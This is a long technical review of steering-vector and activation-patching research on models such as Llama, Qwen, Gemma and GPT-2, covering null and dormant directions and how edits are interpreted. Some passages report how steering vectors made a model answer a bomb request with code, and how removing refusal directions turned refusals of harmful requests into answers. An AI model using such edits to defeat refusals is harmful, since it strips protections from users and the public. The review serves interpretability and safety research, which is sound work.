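
In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples. In the middle layers, the largest singular value was typically a hundred to a thousand times the smallest. In the early and late layers, the ratio reached about a million. Because these ratios are finite, the smallest singular value was not zero, so a single layer typically had no exact null direction.

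The effective rank of the product of the layers' Jacobians fell from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for the whole stack. Effective rank here has a different definition, based on how evenly the squared singular values are spread, so a matrix with singular values 10 and 1 has an effective rank of about 1.06 even though neither direction is null. The result means that a few directions at the first layer influence the final activation far more than the rest do. It supports a practical version of the proposition, in which large parts of a vector may have little effect compared with the most influential directions. It is only indirect evidence about steering, because the calculation ran each layer on a single token in isolation and stopped at the final activation, before the logits.

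Models with RMSNorm, such as Qwen2.5, do have one exact null direction for each prompt. They normalize the final activation just before computing the logits, so moving it along its own direction, for example by doubling it, leaves the logits unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This also keeps the rank of J below d at every earlier layer, so the condition in the proposition holds for any single prompt.

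Observational equivalence requires more, because v and v + v₀ must match on every prompt, and J depends on the prompt. Suppose the final activations on two prompts are (3, 4) and (4, 3). Adding a small multiple of (3, 4) only lengthens the first, so its logits stay the same, but it changes the direction of the second, so its logits can change. A vector that is null for both prompts must lie in the null spaces of both Jacobians, and each new prompt may shrink this shared space.

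An appendix to the earlier version argues that using more prompts doesn't help. In its illustration, the outputs for every prompt depend on the same 3,200 dimensions of the activation and not on the remaining 896. The conclusion follows if prompts share a null space in this way, but the appendix assumes this without measuring it.

Jacobians vary between prompts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared Jacobians from four open models on material such as encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics and news. They warn that the average Jacobian may not resemble any individual one. The average can even have false null directions. If moving along a direction raises a logit by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, the average effect is zero although the logit changes on both prompts. Stacking the Jacobians into one matrix avoids this, because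 a null direction of the stack is null for each prompt separately. A shared null direction could still exist despite the variation, since Jacobians can differ in many ways and still map the same direction to zero.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of activations, which describes how much activations vary along each direction across prompts. This is the wrong quantity because it doesn't measure whether the outputs depend on a direction. Suppose activations vary widely along the first coordinate and hardly at all along the second, but the logits depend only on the second. An estimate based on covariance would treat the second coordinate as null, even though it is the only one that affects the logits.

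Ostrow and colleagues proved that the directions with the strongest average effect on later activations can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the activation variance. They cite Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that the space of directions their Jacobian-based method picks out never held more than 10% of activation variance. In practice, though, Ostrow and colleagues also found that high-variance directions had a surprisingly large effect on later activations compared with random ones. Covariance may therefore hint at where to look for null directions, but only derivatives or interventions can confirm them.

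### Random vectors are a weak test

A vector at right angles to v need not be a null direction. In the toy example, (0, 1, 0) is at right angles to v, yet it directly raises the logit of "Cheers". Venkatesh and Kurapath call their test with 50 vectors "null-space spanning", but they drew those vectors at random from all vectors at right angles to v.

Short random vectors would have little effect on a formality score even if J had no null directions. For small changes, the score responds to movement along one direction, its gradient. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically extends only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. If v had a length of 10, adding a unit vector at right angles would also turn it by less than 6 degrees. We would therefore expect a small value of d whether or not J has null directions, so observing one provides almost no evidence about the null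 space.

In the earlier version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath put the null space at 20 to 25% of the dimensions, so on average at least three quarters of a random vector's squared length can still affect the logits. They suggest that this remainder causes scattered changes across the vocabulary, with no consistent effect on meaning. That seems plausible to me, and it would mean that the similar text scores come from these scattered effects rather than from null directions.

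A small measured difference doesn't establish equivalence unless the measurement is precise enough to rule out a large one. With two independent sets of 100 scores, d has a standard error of about 0.14, so two identical vectors would produce an average absolute d of about 0.11 by chance. The averages in the first test, 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, are close to that value and compatible with no real difference.

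A standard equivalence test requires the 90% confidence interval to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Here the interval would extend about 0.23 on either side of the estimate, so a single comparison would fail even if the measured d were zero. The paper does not include these calculations, which treat the scores as independent. Both vectors steered the model on the same prompts, so pairing the scores by prompt might make the analysis more precise.

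### What the logits show

The logit test avoids some of these problems because it uses an added vector as long as v. For formality in Qwen, adding this vector to v moved the logits almost as far as steering with v did (see the previous section). A null direction would have barely moved them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath still count the test as support. They divide the distance between v and v + v⊥, where v⊥ is the added vector, by the distance between v and an unrelated random vector of the same length. They interpret any ratio below 1 as evidence of equivalence, and their ratios range from 0.47 to 0.73.

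We would expect such values from the vectors' lengths even if there were no null directions. If v and v⊥ both have length L, then v + v⊥ is a distance L from v. A random vector of length L is almost at right angles to v, so by Pythagoras' theorem it is about √2 × L away. If J stretched all directions equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The paper does not make this comparison.

Ratios below 0.71 do carry some information. Let a be the distance that v moves the logits and b the distance that v⊥ moves them. If the effects of v and of random vectors are at right angles to each other, the ratio is

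b / √(a² + b²)

and the reported distances fit this pattern well. A ratio of 0.47 then means that v⊥ moved the logits about 53% as far as v did, and 0.73 means that it moved them about 7% further. So in some cases v had about twice the effect of a random vector of the same length, which is unsurprising for a vector built from contrasting prompts.

The generated text may change much less than the logits. In the earlier version, steering with v and with v + v⊥ gave the same most likely next token in 81 to 96% of cases. The text scores measure this kind of equivalence. Interpreting these percentages also requires knowing how often steering with v leaves the unsteered model's most likely token unchanged, since steering for formality may not affect most tokens.

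### Null directions that must exist

These objections don't affect the algebra, and its condition is guaranteed to hold for the measurements that steering researchers usually make. Suppose a researcher records one number per prompt, such as the logit of "Regards" minus the logit of "Cheers". The derivatives of that number with respect to the steering vector form one row of 4,096 entries. With 100 prompts there are 100 rows, so the rank is at most 100, and changes to the steering vector within a subspace of at least 3,996 dimensions have no first-order effect on any of the 100 numbers. This holds for any differentiable network with activations of that size. The same count applies if the number is a formality score averaged over many sampled texts for each prompt.

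Recording all the logits on the same 100 prompts would give about five million rows, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The evidence therefore supports a strong claim about narrow behavioral tests, but it does not establish whether many vectors have the same effect on every logit for every prompt. Vectors that match on a narrow test can still differ elsewhere, as v and w in the previous section did in their effect on "Bye".

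Anyone with the model's weights can compute these derivatives and test this directly. The researcher would find directions that barely affect the score across one set of prompts, add a vector along them that is as long as v, and compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length. Repeating the test on new prompts and at larger strengths would show how far the equivalence extends. With one score per prompt, each new prompt removes at most one dimension from the null space, so eliminating it would take at least 4,096 prompts, and nearly null directions could still remain.

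## Separate directions and separate locations with the same effect

Adding a null direction to a steering vector v gives a vector that still contains all of v. Some researchers have looked for vectors with no component along v that steer the model the same way, and have often found them. Others have moved the edit to a different part of the network and often found that the behavior still changes.

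### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code

Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, worked with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose activations have 2,048 coordinates. He started with a vector of length 7 that makes the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. When a user asks how to build a bomb, for example, the steered model defines a Python class called "Bomb" instead of refusing. The vector came from an unsupervised search for vectors of that length that have a large effect on the activations at layer 16.

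Jacob G-W then generated more vectors, one at a time:

1. Steer with the original vector on some prompt and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens.
2. Train a new vector at layer 8, by gradient descent, to reproduce those layer-16 activations.
3. After every training step, remove from the new vector any component along the original and along all the vectors found so far.

The third step makes all the vectors orthogonal (at right angles) to one another. The procedure doesn't limit their length, and roughly the first 700 were about 20 long, almost three times as long as the original.

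A 2,048-dimensional space can hold at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors. The procedure found 1,558 before the rest shrank to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python and sometimes in what looks like JavaScript. Jacob G-W also compared the next-token probabilities under each new vector with those under the original, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence stayed close to zero for about 700 vectors, then swung between low and high values, and finally stayed high. These measurements cover only one position in one prompt, but Jacob G-W reports that the code-writing also occurs with other prompts.

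The model refused the request as usual with the average of the first 20 new vectors. It also refused with individual vectors shortened to length 7. A reader pointed out that the average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is only 4.5 for n = 20. When Jacob G-W scaled the averages back up, they made the model write code again.

### The linear explanation and where it fails

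The theory of null directions suggests a simple account of these vectors. Perhaps they all contain the same small effective part r, and the remainder of each has no first-order effect:

vᵢ = r + nᵢ, with Jnᵢ = 0

Here J is the Jacobian from layer 8 to the logits, and r is orthogonal to all of J's null directions. Vectors vᵢ and vⱼ that share the component r can still be orthogonal if their remainders, nᵢ and nⱼ, point away from each other. Their dot product vᵢ·vⱼ equals |r|² + nᵢ·nⱼ, so it is zero when nᵢ·nⱼ = −|r|².

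Keeping many remainders apart in this way takes a lot of length. For k vectors, the squared length of the sum of the remainders is

|n₁ + … + nₖ|² = Σ|nᵢ|² − k(k − 1)|r|²

and it cannot be negative. The mean of |nᵢ|² is therefore at least (k − 1)|r|². Adding |r|² gives

mean of |vᵢ|² ≥ k|r|²

For 800 vectors of length 20, r can be at most 20/√800 ≈ 0.71 long. On this account, at most 1/800 of each vector's squared length produces the whole effect, and a vector along r a tenth as long as the original would make the model write code.

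This account also implies that the plain average of the vectors should work exactly as well as any single vector, however short the average is. The average is r plus the average of the remainders, and J maps those remainders to zero. Jacob G-W's averages provide a test of this prediction.

This prediction holds even if the vectors have different effects. A token is the most likely next token when its logit is higher than every other logit. If the logits change linearly with the steering vector, and 20 vectors each make the same token most likely, then their average does too, because the average of 20 positive gaps is positive. Jacob G-W sampled the outputs, so a single refusal could be chance, but the recovery after rescaling suggests that the vector's length was the cause. A linear approximation is therefore not enough for edits of this size.

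A simple nonlinear rule fits the averages much better. Under this rule, the push toward code equals the squared length of the edit within some large subspace that contains all the new vectors. The table applies the rule to the edits that Jacob G-W tried, assuming each new vector has length 20.

| Edit | Length | Squared length | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new vector | 20 | 400 | Code |
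| Average of two | 14.1 | 200 | Code, a refusal, or a mixture |
| Average of three | 11.5 | 133 | An answer in prose |
| One new vector, shortened | 7 | 49 | Refusal |
| Average of 20 | 4.5 | 20 | Refusal |
| Averages scaled back up | 20 | 400 | Code |

The model writes code reliably only in the rows with the largest squared length. The rule can't be the whole mechanism, because the original vector works at length 7. Under the rule, reversing a code vector would also leave its effect unchanged, which would be easy to test. Because the rule is purely quadratic, every direction in the subspace is a null direction to first order, yet all of them produce code at length 20.

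### Redundancy or unnatural states?

One reader of the post showed that at most 11 mutually orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction, because the squares of their cosines with that direction add up to at most 1. If the vectors can have cosines of up to 0.01 with each other, the limit rises only to 12. This rules out another reader's suggestion that a high-dimensional space has room for a great many orthogonal vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to a single true code direction.

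A single direction can have a cosine of 0.035 with each of 800 orthogonal vectors, but it cannot exceed that with all of them. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.022 with a given direction, and about one in 18 would exceed 0.035. If such a small overlap were enough, a researcher could find code vectors of length 20 by drawing a few dozen vectors at random.

The activations at layer 16 were nearly collinear under the different code vectors and much less similar under random ones. A different reply attributed this to the nonlinearity of the layers in between, but a linear map can also send orthogonal vectors to the same output, as vᵢ = r + nᵢ shows. Since the training procedure rewarded matching activations at layer 16, finding them mainly confirms that the training worked. The observation does show that the number of "code directions" depends on the layer, because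 edits that are orthogonal at layer 8 are nearly collinear by layer 16.

Jacob G-W suggests that the model might represent a common concept such as code in several redundant directions, so that it can use whichever one interferes least with the other active concepts, but doubts that this would take 800 directions. Jacob G-W also suggests that the new vectors might push the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and that the later layers happen to respond to those states with code.

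The vectors' lengths only weakly favor this second hypothesis, because training didn't penalize length and could have produced long vectors even if shorter ones would have worked. The vectors' success on several prompts doesn't count against the hypothesis, since an edit can be unnatural on every prompt. Better evidence would come from checking whether the model's activations move along these vectors when it writes code without steering.

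Orthogonal substitutes are sometimes hard to find. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to math problems. At layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it also trained vectors that had to be orthogonal to the originals, and neither performed as well. This doesn't prove that no equivalent exists. Still, a behavior like writing code may be unusually easy to trigger, since a first token such as "class" largely determines the rest of the output, whereas solving a math problem takes many correct steps.

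### Several directions for refusal

Arditi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models, but later work has found many directions that control it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors from 11 sets of prompts, which included requests for hate speech, questions with missing information, and questions that treat the model as if it had a body. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between two of these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal.

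The test set contained equal numbers of prompts that the unsteered model refused and prompts that it answered, so its refusal rate started at 50% for both harmful and harmless requests. At the strength Joad and colleagues report for Gemma, each of the 11 vectors raised both rates to at least 92%. Differences between vectors are hard to see when all the rates are so close to 100%, but they also found similar trade-offs between the two rates at lower strengths. One clear exception occurred in another model, Qwen-7B-Chat, where the vector for incomplete requests left the rates at 50% and 47%.

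Counting refusals misses a difference in what the model writes. Steering with the vector for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the vectors for harmful content produced moral judgments or warnings about safety and the law.

Removing the directions revealed further differences between them. In Qwen, removing a single direction turned between 0.9% and 73.5% of the refusals of harmful requests into answers, depending on the direction. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets turned 87.1% into answers. So vectors that have nearly the same effect when added can have very different effects when removed, as the algebra of null directions predicts.

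The linear explanation fails for the code vectors but is plausible here. If 11 vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.5, about 55% of each vector's squared length lies along their average. Joad and colleagues also argue for a shared component on other grounds. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and found that the different kinds of refusal share some of these directions.

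The cosines are weak evidence for a common refusal component, because ten of the 11 vectors come from subtracting the same average over harmless prompts, which can itself make the vectors similar. For example, if the averages for hate speech, incomplete questions and harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The vectors from the harmless average to the other two then have a cosine of exactly 0.5, whatever the prompts are about. The strong effect of removing the mixed direction is better evidence for a common component.

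Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They trained a direction so that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones while changing little else. They then trained several orthogonal directions b₁, …, b_N together and asked the same of every combination

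r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

The set of such combinations is a cone. Directions inside these cones work because the training included them, whereas plain averages of the code vectors stop working. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though the least effective directions got worse as the dimension increased.

Five orthogonal directions can all have a cosine of 0.45 with one other direction, so the existence of a five-dimensional cone doesn't establish five separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that orthogonal directions can interact. When they removed one of two orthogonal refusal directions, the activations in later layers aligned less with the other, because those layers compute their updates from the edited activation.

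They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition and still controlled refusal, though each added direction had a weaker effect. Removing several at once reduced refusal more than removing one. This is the best evidence so far that refusal depends on more than one direction. However, all the directions were trained on the same target responses, and two directions that meet the condition could still act on the same later component.

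### Vectors trained to produce a chosen text

The code vectors and the refusal cones both came from using gradient descent to optimize for a desired result. Knowing how much a single vector can make a model do helps in judging what the success of such a search means.

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes experiments from 2019 on small recurrent language models, which process text one token at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Adding one trained vector at every step made the largest of these models reproduce sequences of up to 28 randomly chosen tokens almost perfectly. In later experiments on GPT-2, adding a vector at one layer and only at the first position was enough to reproduce nearly every sentence.

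Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a vector that takes the place of a token at the start of the input. With the model's weights fixed, one such vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. The limit for lists of random words was 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues point out that even a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers has 32,768 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so such a vector could in principle specify about 1,931 tokens.

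Llama presumably had no direction for that list of random words before the training began. Finding a vector by optimization therefore shows that the model can be made to produce a behavior, but doesn't show whether it already represented the corresponding concept. This objection is weaker for ordinary steering vectors, for two reasons. A vector for formality has to work on many prompts, which constrains it more than a single target text does. And a mean-difference vector is computed without searching over outputs, so it isn't fitted to them.

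Many different trained vectors can also reproduce the same text. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) notes that Kuratov and colleagues' vectors for the same text often ended up far apart when training started from different random values. Points on the straight line between two of these vectors reproduced the text very poorly. In their own variant, Mezentsev and Oseledets used two trained vectors to generate the entire text in one pass. They trained curves to join different solutions for the same text and found that the solutions form connected regions.

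If null directions were the only source of ambiguity, the equivalence class would be flat, so the average of any two equivalent vectors would belong to it. This fails for both the code vectors and the text vectors. A researcher who finds two equivalent vectors at realistic strengths therefore can't assume that the vectors between them are equivalent too.

Such different solutions can arise without an orthogonality constraint. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes vectors trained to make a model treat a codename such as "abcdef" as a particular function, for instance division by four. Five training runs for the same function gave vectors with low cosine similarity to each other and to the most obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations on the real function and on the codename.

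### Separate locations

Researchers also use edits to argue that a particular part of a network stores or controls something. Hase and colleagues tested this argument for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used causal tracing, which identifies the layers that seem to matter most for recalling a fact by restoring their activations in a run with a corrupted prompt. The tracing results barely predicted which layer's weights were best to edit to change the fact. Edits in other layers could work just as well, although one would expect edits in the identified layers to work best.

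*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a similar claim about truthfulness. The attention part of a transformer layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each adds an update to the residual stream. The model in the paper, Alpaca-7B, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, 1,024 in total. An earlier method trains a linear probe on every head to distinguish true from false answers, then adds a mean-difference vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. This makes the model's answers more truthful, and editing all the heads works no better.

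Wang and Veitch first repeated this and compared the chosen heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, constructing the vectors the same way. They scored answers by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, because a model can avoid all falsehoods by giving empty answers. Intervening on the chosen heads produced much better scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would consider this a strong control.

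Wang and Veitch then replaced the mean-difference vectors with edits trained to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. At the chosen heads, the trained edits worked about as well as training the corresponding weights in every layer, and they often worked just as well at the random sets of heads that had failed before. When Wang and Veitch tried 24 randomly selected heads one at a time, five heads each matched the full training, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

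The chosen heads had looked special because the first comparison tested the method used to compute the edit along with the location. Both the probe and the mean-difference vector depend on how clearly a head's activations separate true from false answers. In a head that barely separates them, the difference between the averages is mostly noise, and adding noise there shows little about what a better edit to that head could do.

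A rough calculation illustrates how much a better edit can gain. Each head outputs 128 numbers, so it can move the 4,096-dimensional residual stream only within a 128-dimensional subspace. Suppose truthful answers require movement along some fixed direction, and the subspace is random relative to it. An arbitrary vector in the subspace typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with that direction, while the best one has a cosine of about 0.18, 11 times as much. Training finds a vector close to the best one at any head. The simple recipe already achieves part of this gain at a head with an informative mean difference.

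The trained edits had another advantage, which makes the word "single-head" a little misleading. Wang and Veitch let the strength of the edit vary with the activations:

change to the residual stream = (a·o) W_h b_h

Here o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, W_h b_h is the direction in which head h moves the stream, and a and b_h are both learned during training. The method restricts b_h to the selected heads but does not restrict a in the same way, so an edit written through one head could use information about truthfulness from other heads in the layer. Using a constant vector at a single head would be a stricter test of that head.

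The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on one measure, multiple-choice accuracy, which compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed true and false answers. A model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still write something else. Wang and Veitch suggest that the chosen heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than for what it generates, but caution that this is not rigorous evidence. The probes and the multiple-choice test also use fixed answers from the same data set, which alone might explain a small advantage.

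Their experiment covers one model and one data set, with other models judging the answers. Even so, it is a clear counterexample to the inference that a successful edit identifies a unique location. To claim that a behavior depends on a particular place, a researcher has to search equally hard for edits elsewhere and show that they fail.

Steering at different layers can also have similar effects. When Sinii and colleagues trained a steering vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a time, average accuracy on six math benchmarks reached about 36 to 40% for most layers, compared with 14% without steering. To test whether an early vector turns into the later ones as its effect passes through the network, they measured how it shifted the activations at each later layer. The shifts were nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at those layers, which suggests that the vectors work in different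 ways.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a related case, in which a vector from layer 3 did not align with any of the vectors trained on other data sets but still worked on one of those data sets. Low cosine similarities between vectors from different layers are hard to interpret on their own, because a model may represent the same thing along different directions in different layers. Measuring the shift at the later layer, as Sinii and colleagues did, is therefore more informative.

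The vector at the last layer mainly makes the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt, without any steering, gave about three quarters of the improvement. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores might have concluded that the vector represents mathematical reasoning.

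## Dormant directions: when patching part of a state creates the effect

A trained steering vector can push a model into states that ordinary text never produces. Subspace patching can do the same, because it combines parts of two different runs. Makelov and colleagues showed that this combination can itself create the effect that researchers then attribute to the patched direction.

Their account requires two kinds of direction. Activations may differ between inputs along a null direction, which they call causally disconnected, but the difference does not affect the output. Moving an activation along a dormant direction would change the output, but activations do not vary along that direction across the inputs under study.

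Patching along the null direction or the dormant direction alone doesn't change the output. The output doesn't depend on the null direction, and the two inputs have the same value along the dormant direction, so the patch changes nothing there. Patching along a direction halfway between them can change the output. The inputs' difference along the null direction determines how far the patch moves the activation, and part of that movement is along the dormant direction.

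### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes one number x, computes the hidden state h = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals the input. h₁ is a null direction, h₂ is dormant because it is always 0, and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows a run on the input 1 with values patched in from a run on the input 5.

| Patch | Hidden state | Output |
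|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the activation's component along the direction is 1/√2 for input 1 and 5/√2 for input 5. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). No input produces the resulting state, because h₂ is 0 for every input. Yet the output is the same as when h₃ is patched, so both directions would get a perfect score on a behavioral test.

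An equal mixture of the null and dormant parts has the strongest effect. If the direction has weight cos α on the null part and sin α on the dormant part, the patch moves the activation along the dormant part by an amount proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at α = 45°. A search for directions with large effects will therefore tend to find such mixtures wherever both parts exist.

### A strong direction in a layer that contributes little

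The main experiment uses GPT-2 Small and sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 and 10 use that record to find and copy the other name.

Makelov and colleagues patched activations at the last token between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names. The correct next word in both is "Mary". But if a patch carries over only information about the name order, the later heads attend to the wrong place and the model shifts toward "John". They measured the average percentage fall in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name typically has the higher logit.

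They first used DAS to look for a direction inside the MLP (feed-forward) layer of layer 8. The MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by a matrix, W_out, to get an update of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on anything later. Unlike the nearly null directions of a whole network, these are exactly null for every prompt and every size of edit. The earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the task.

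They then ran DAS on the residual stream just after layer 8. The table compares the two searches. It splits each direction into the part that later computation can use and the null part, and gives the effect of patching along each.

| Patch | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Usable part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
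| Null part of that direction | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP layer, patching one direction cuts the logit difference almost in half, although patching the entire activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Removing the null part of the direction eliminates most of its effect. The usable part is about 0.75 long. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, differences along the usable part account for about 0.75² × 13.5, or 8, percentage points of the 46.7-point drop, and the other 39 or so come from differences along the null part, which have no effect in an ordinary run.

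Further tests support this explanation. The null part separates the two name orders much better than the usable part does, so the usable part is close to dormant. The test sentences had new names and a new template, so overfitting is an unlikely cause. A search for 100 directions at once produced a 62% fall, so the effect is not limited to single directions.

In the most telling test, Makelov and colleagues built an MLP layer with random weights, trained a direction in it, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the original direction had, so the effect evidently does not depend on anything the layer has learned.

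They expect such directions in almost any MLP layer between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one that uses it. The layer receives the feature as input, so its hidden activations vary with the feature, including along null directions. Another hidden direction can write to the residual stream in a direction that affects the later component. They also found such directions for facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower, which may explain why editing a fact can work in layers that do not store it.

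### What validated the residual-stream direction

In the residual stream, the effect remains without the null part. "Null" has a looser meaning there, because no direction after layer 8 is null for every later component. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as null if the three main name-copying heads do not respond to it. The 13.9% in the table shows that this definition is only approximate.

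They therefore looked for other evidence by computing the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of those three heads from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Activations along both directions clearly separated the two name orders. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that record the order also write to the DAS direction.

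All updates at a token position pass through its residual stream, so a signal from an earlier component cannot bypass a patch there. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream rather than inside an MLP layer. They also recommend checking the result with evidence beyond the model's outputs.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly object that removing the null part can make a good direction fail, and they demonstrate this with h₃ in the toy network.

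The output there depends only on movement along (0, 2, 1), so the only part of h₃ = (0, 0, 1) that affects it is the projection onto that line, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues put this projection into the patching formula, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. By this test, h₃ would count as an illusion even though it plainly carries the signal.

The calculation uses a vector shorter than one, whereas patching along a line requires a vector of length one. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the failure worse, but in fact it removes it:

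| Direction | Output with the full direction | Usable part, not rescaled | Usable part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Their conclusion about the toy network still holds, but for a different reason. Both directions pass with rescaling, and both lose most of their effect without it, though h₃ loses more. The test cannot distinguish them because the output depends on a single line, and the usable part of every direction lies on that line. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer has 768 usable dimensions.

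Activations vary with the inputs, and nothing keeps that variation out of the null space of the next matrix. A direction that describes how a model encodes a feature will usually have a component in that null space, so having one is not a defect.

Wu and colleagues also think the experimental evidence is weak:

- The MLP direction had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 4.2%, on a task that GPT-2 gets right more than 90% of the time. They consider this a failure to find any structure, not the discovery of a misleading one.
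- The logit difference can fall by half without any change in behavior, for example when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025.
- Plots of how activations vary along the two parts are correlational, and activations that track a concept closely may have no effect on the output.
- In the experiment on facts, each direction was the result of training on a single pair of prompts. A direction that always produces the second prompt's answer is easy to find and says little about how the model recalls facts.

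The objection about facts is convincing, since a direction fitted to one pair may not work for any other. The one about the logit difference is weaker here. GPT-2's average logit difference on the task is about 3.3, or odds of about 27 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% fall would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, a large change even if the right name usually remains more likely. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components normally share this signal, so one of them may matter without being able to reverse the answer alone.

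In their own run of DAS, Wu and colleagues got 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They conclude that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. So the two groups agree about the model but disagree about whether the DAS result was misleading. A researcher who required high accuracy would have discarded the MLP direction, while one who looked at logit differences might have kept it.

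### What the dispute turns on

Both groups accept the algebra, and the algebra does not favor h₃. It can be written as a sum of two perpendicular vectors:

(0, 0, 1) = ⅓(1, −1, 2) + ⅓(−1, 1, 1)

Moving the hidden state along (1, −1, 2) leaves the output unchanged, although the state varies along this direction as the input changes. Moving it along (−1, 1, 1) changes the output, but no change of input moves the state that way. So h₃ is a mixture of a null and a dormant direction, just like (1, 1, 0). Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and give rotated coordinates in which h₃ and (1, 1, 0) swap roles. In the toy network, h₃ looks like the true carrier only because it happens to be a coordinate.

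They respond that real networks have natural boundaries. A similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the hidden units of an MLP layer with the residual stream, and different components of a transformer appear to do different jobs.

They also consider another reading of the experiment, in which the MLP layer has two directions that both carry the order of the names but whose effects cancel. Patching along one of them would then expose a real signal. They find this unlikely because the same argument applies to every MLP layer on the path and even to random weights, and it would be surprising if all of these layers contained signals that cancel almost exactly.

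Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of this kind as evidence of "latent causal structure". It would be a fact about what the network can do when someone edits its state. The dispute is about whether representing something includes such capacities or only what happens in ordinary runs. The narrower meaning is the relevant one for learning what the model uses without intervention, and under that meaning the −8% for the whole layer matters more than the 46.7% for one direction.

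### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general method. It uses whole-state patching as the reference for any direction patched at the same site, because whole-state patching involves no training and its effect therefore cannot be a product of a training objective. The paper also explains why patching part of an activation so often has a larger effect than patching all of it.

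Call the input that receives the patch the base and the input that supplies the values the source. Let z be the logit of the source's next token minus the logit of the base's, Δ the difference between their activations at the site, and w the gradient of z there. To first order, whole-state patching changes z by w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length one moves the activation by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

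e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

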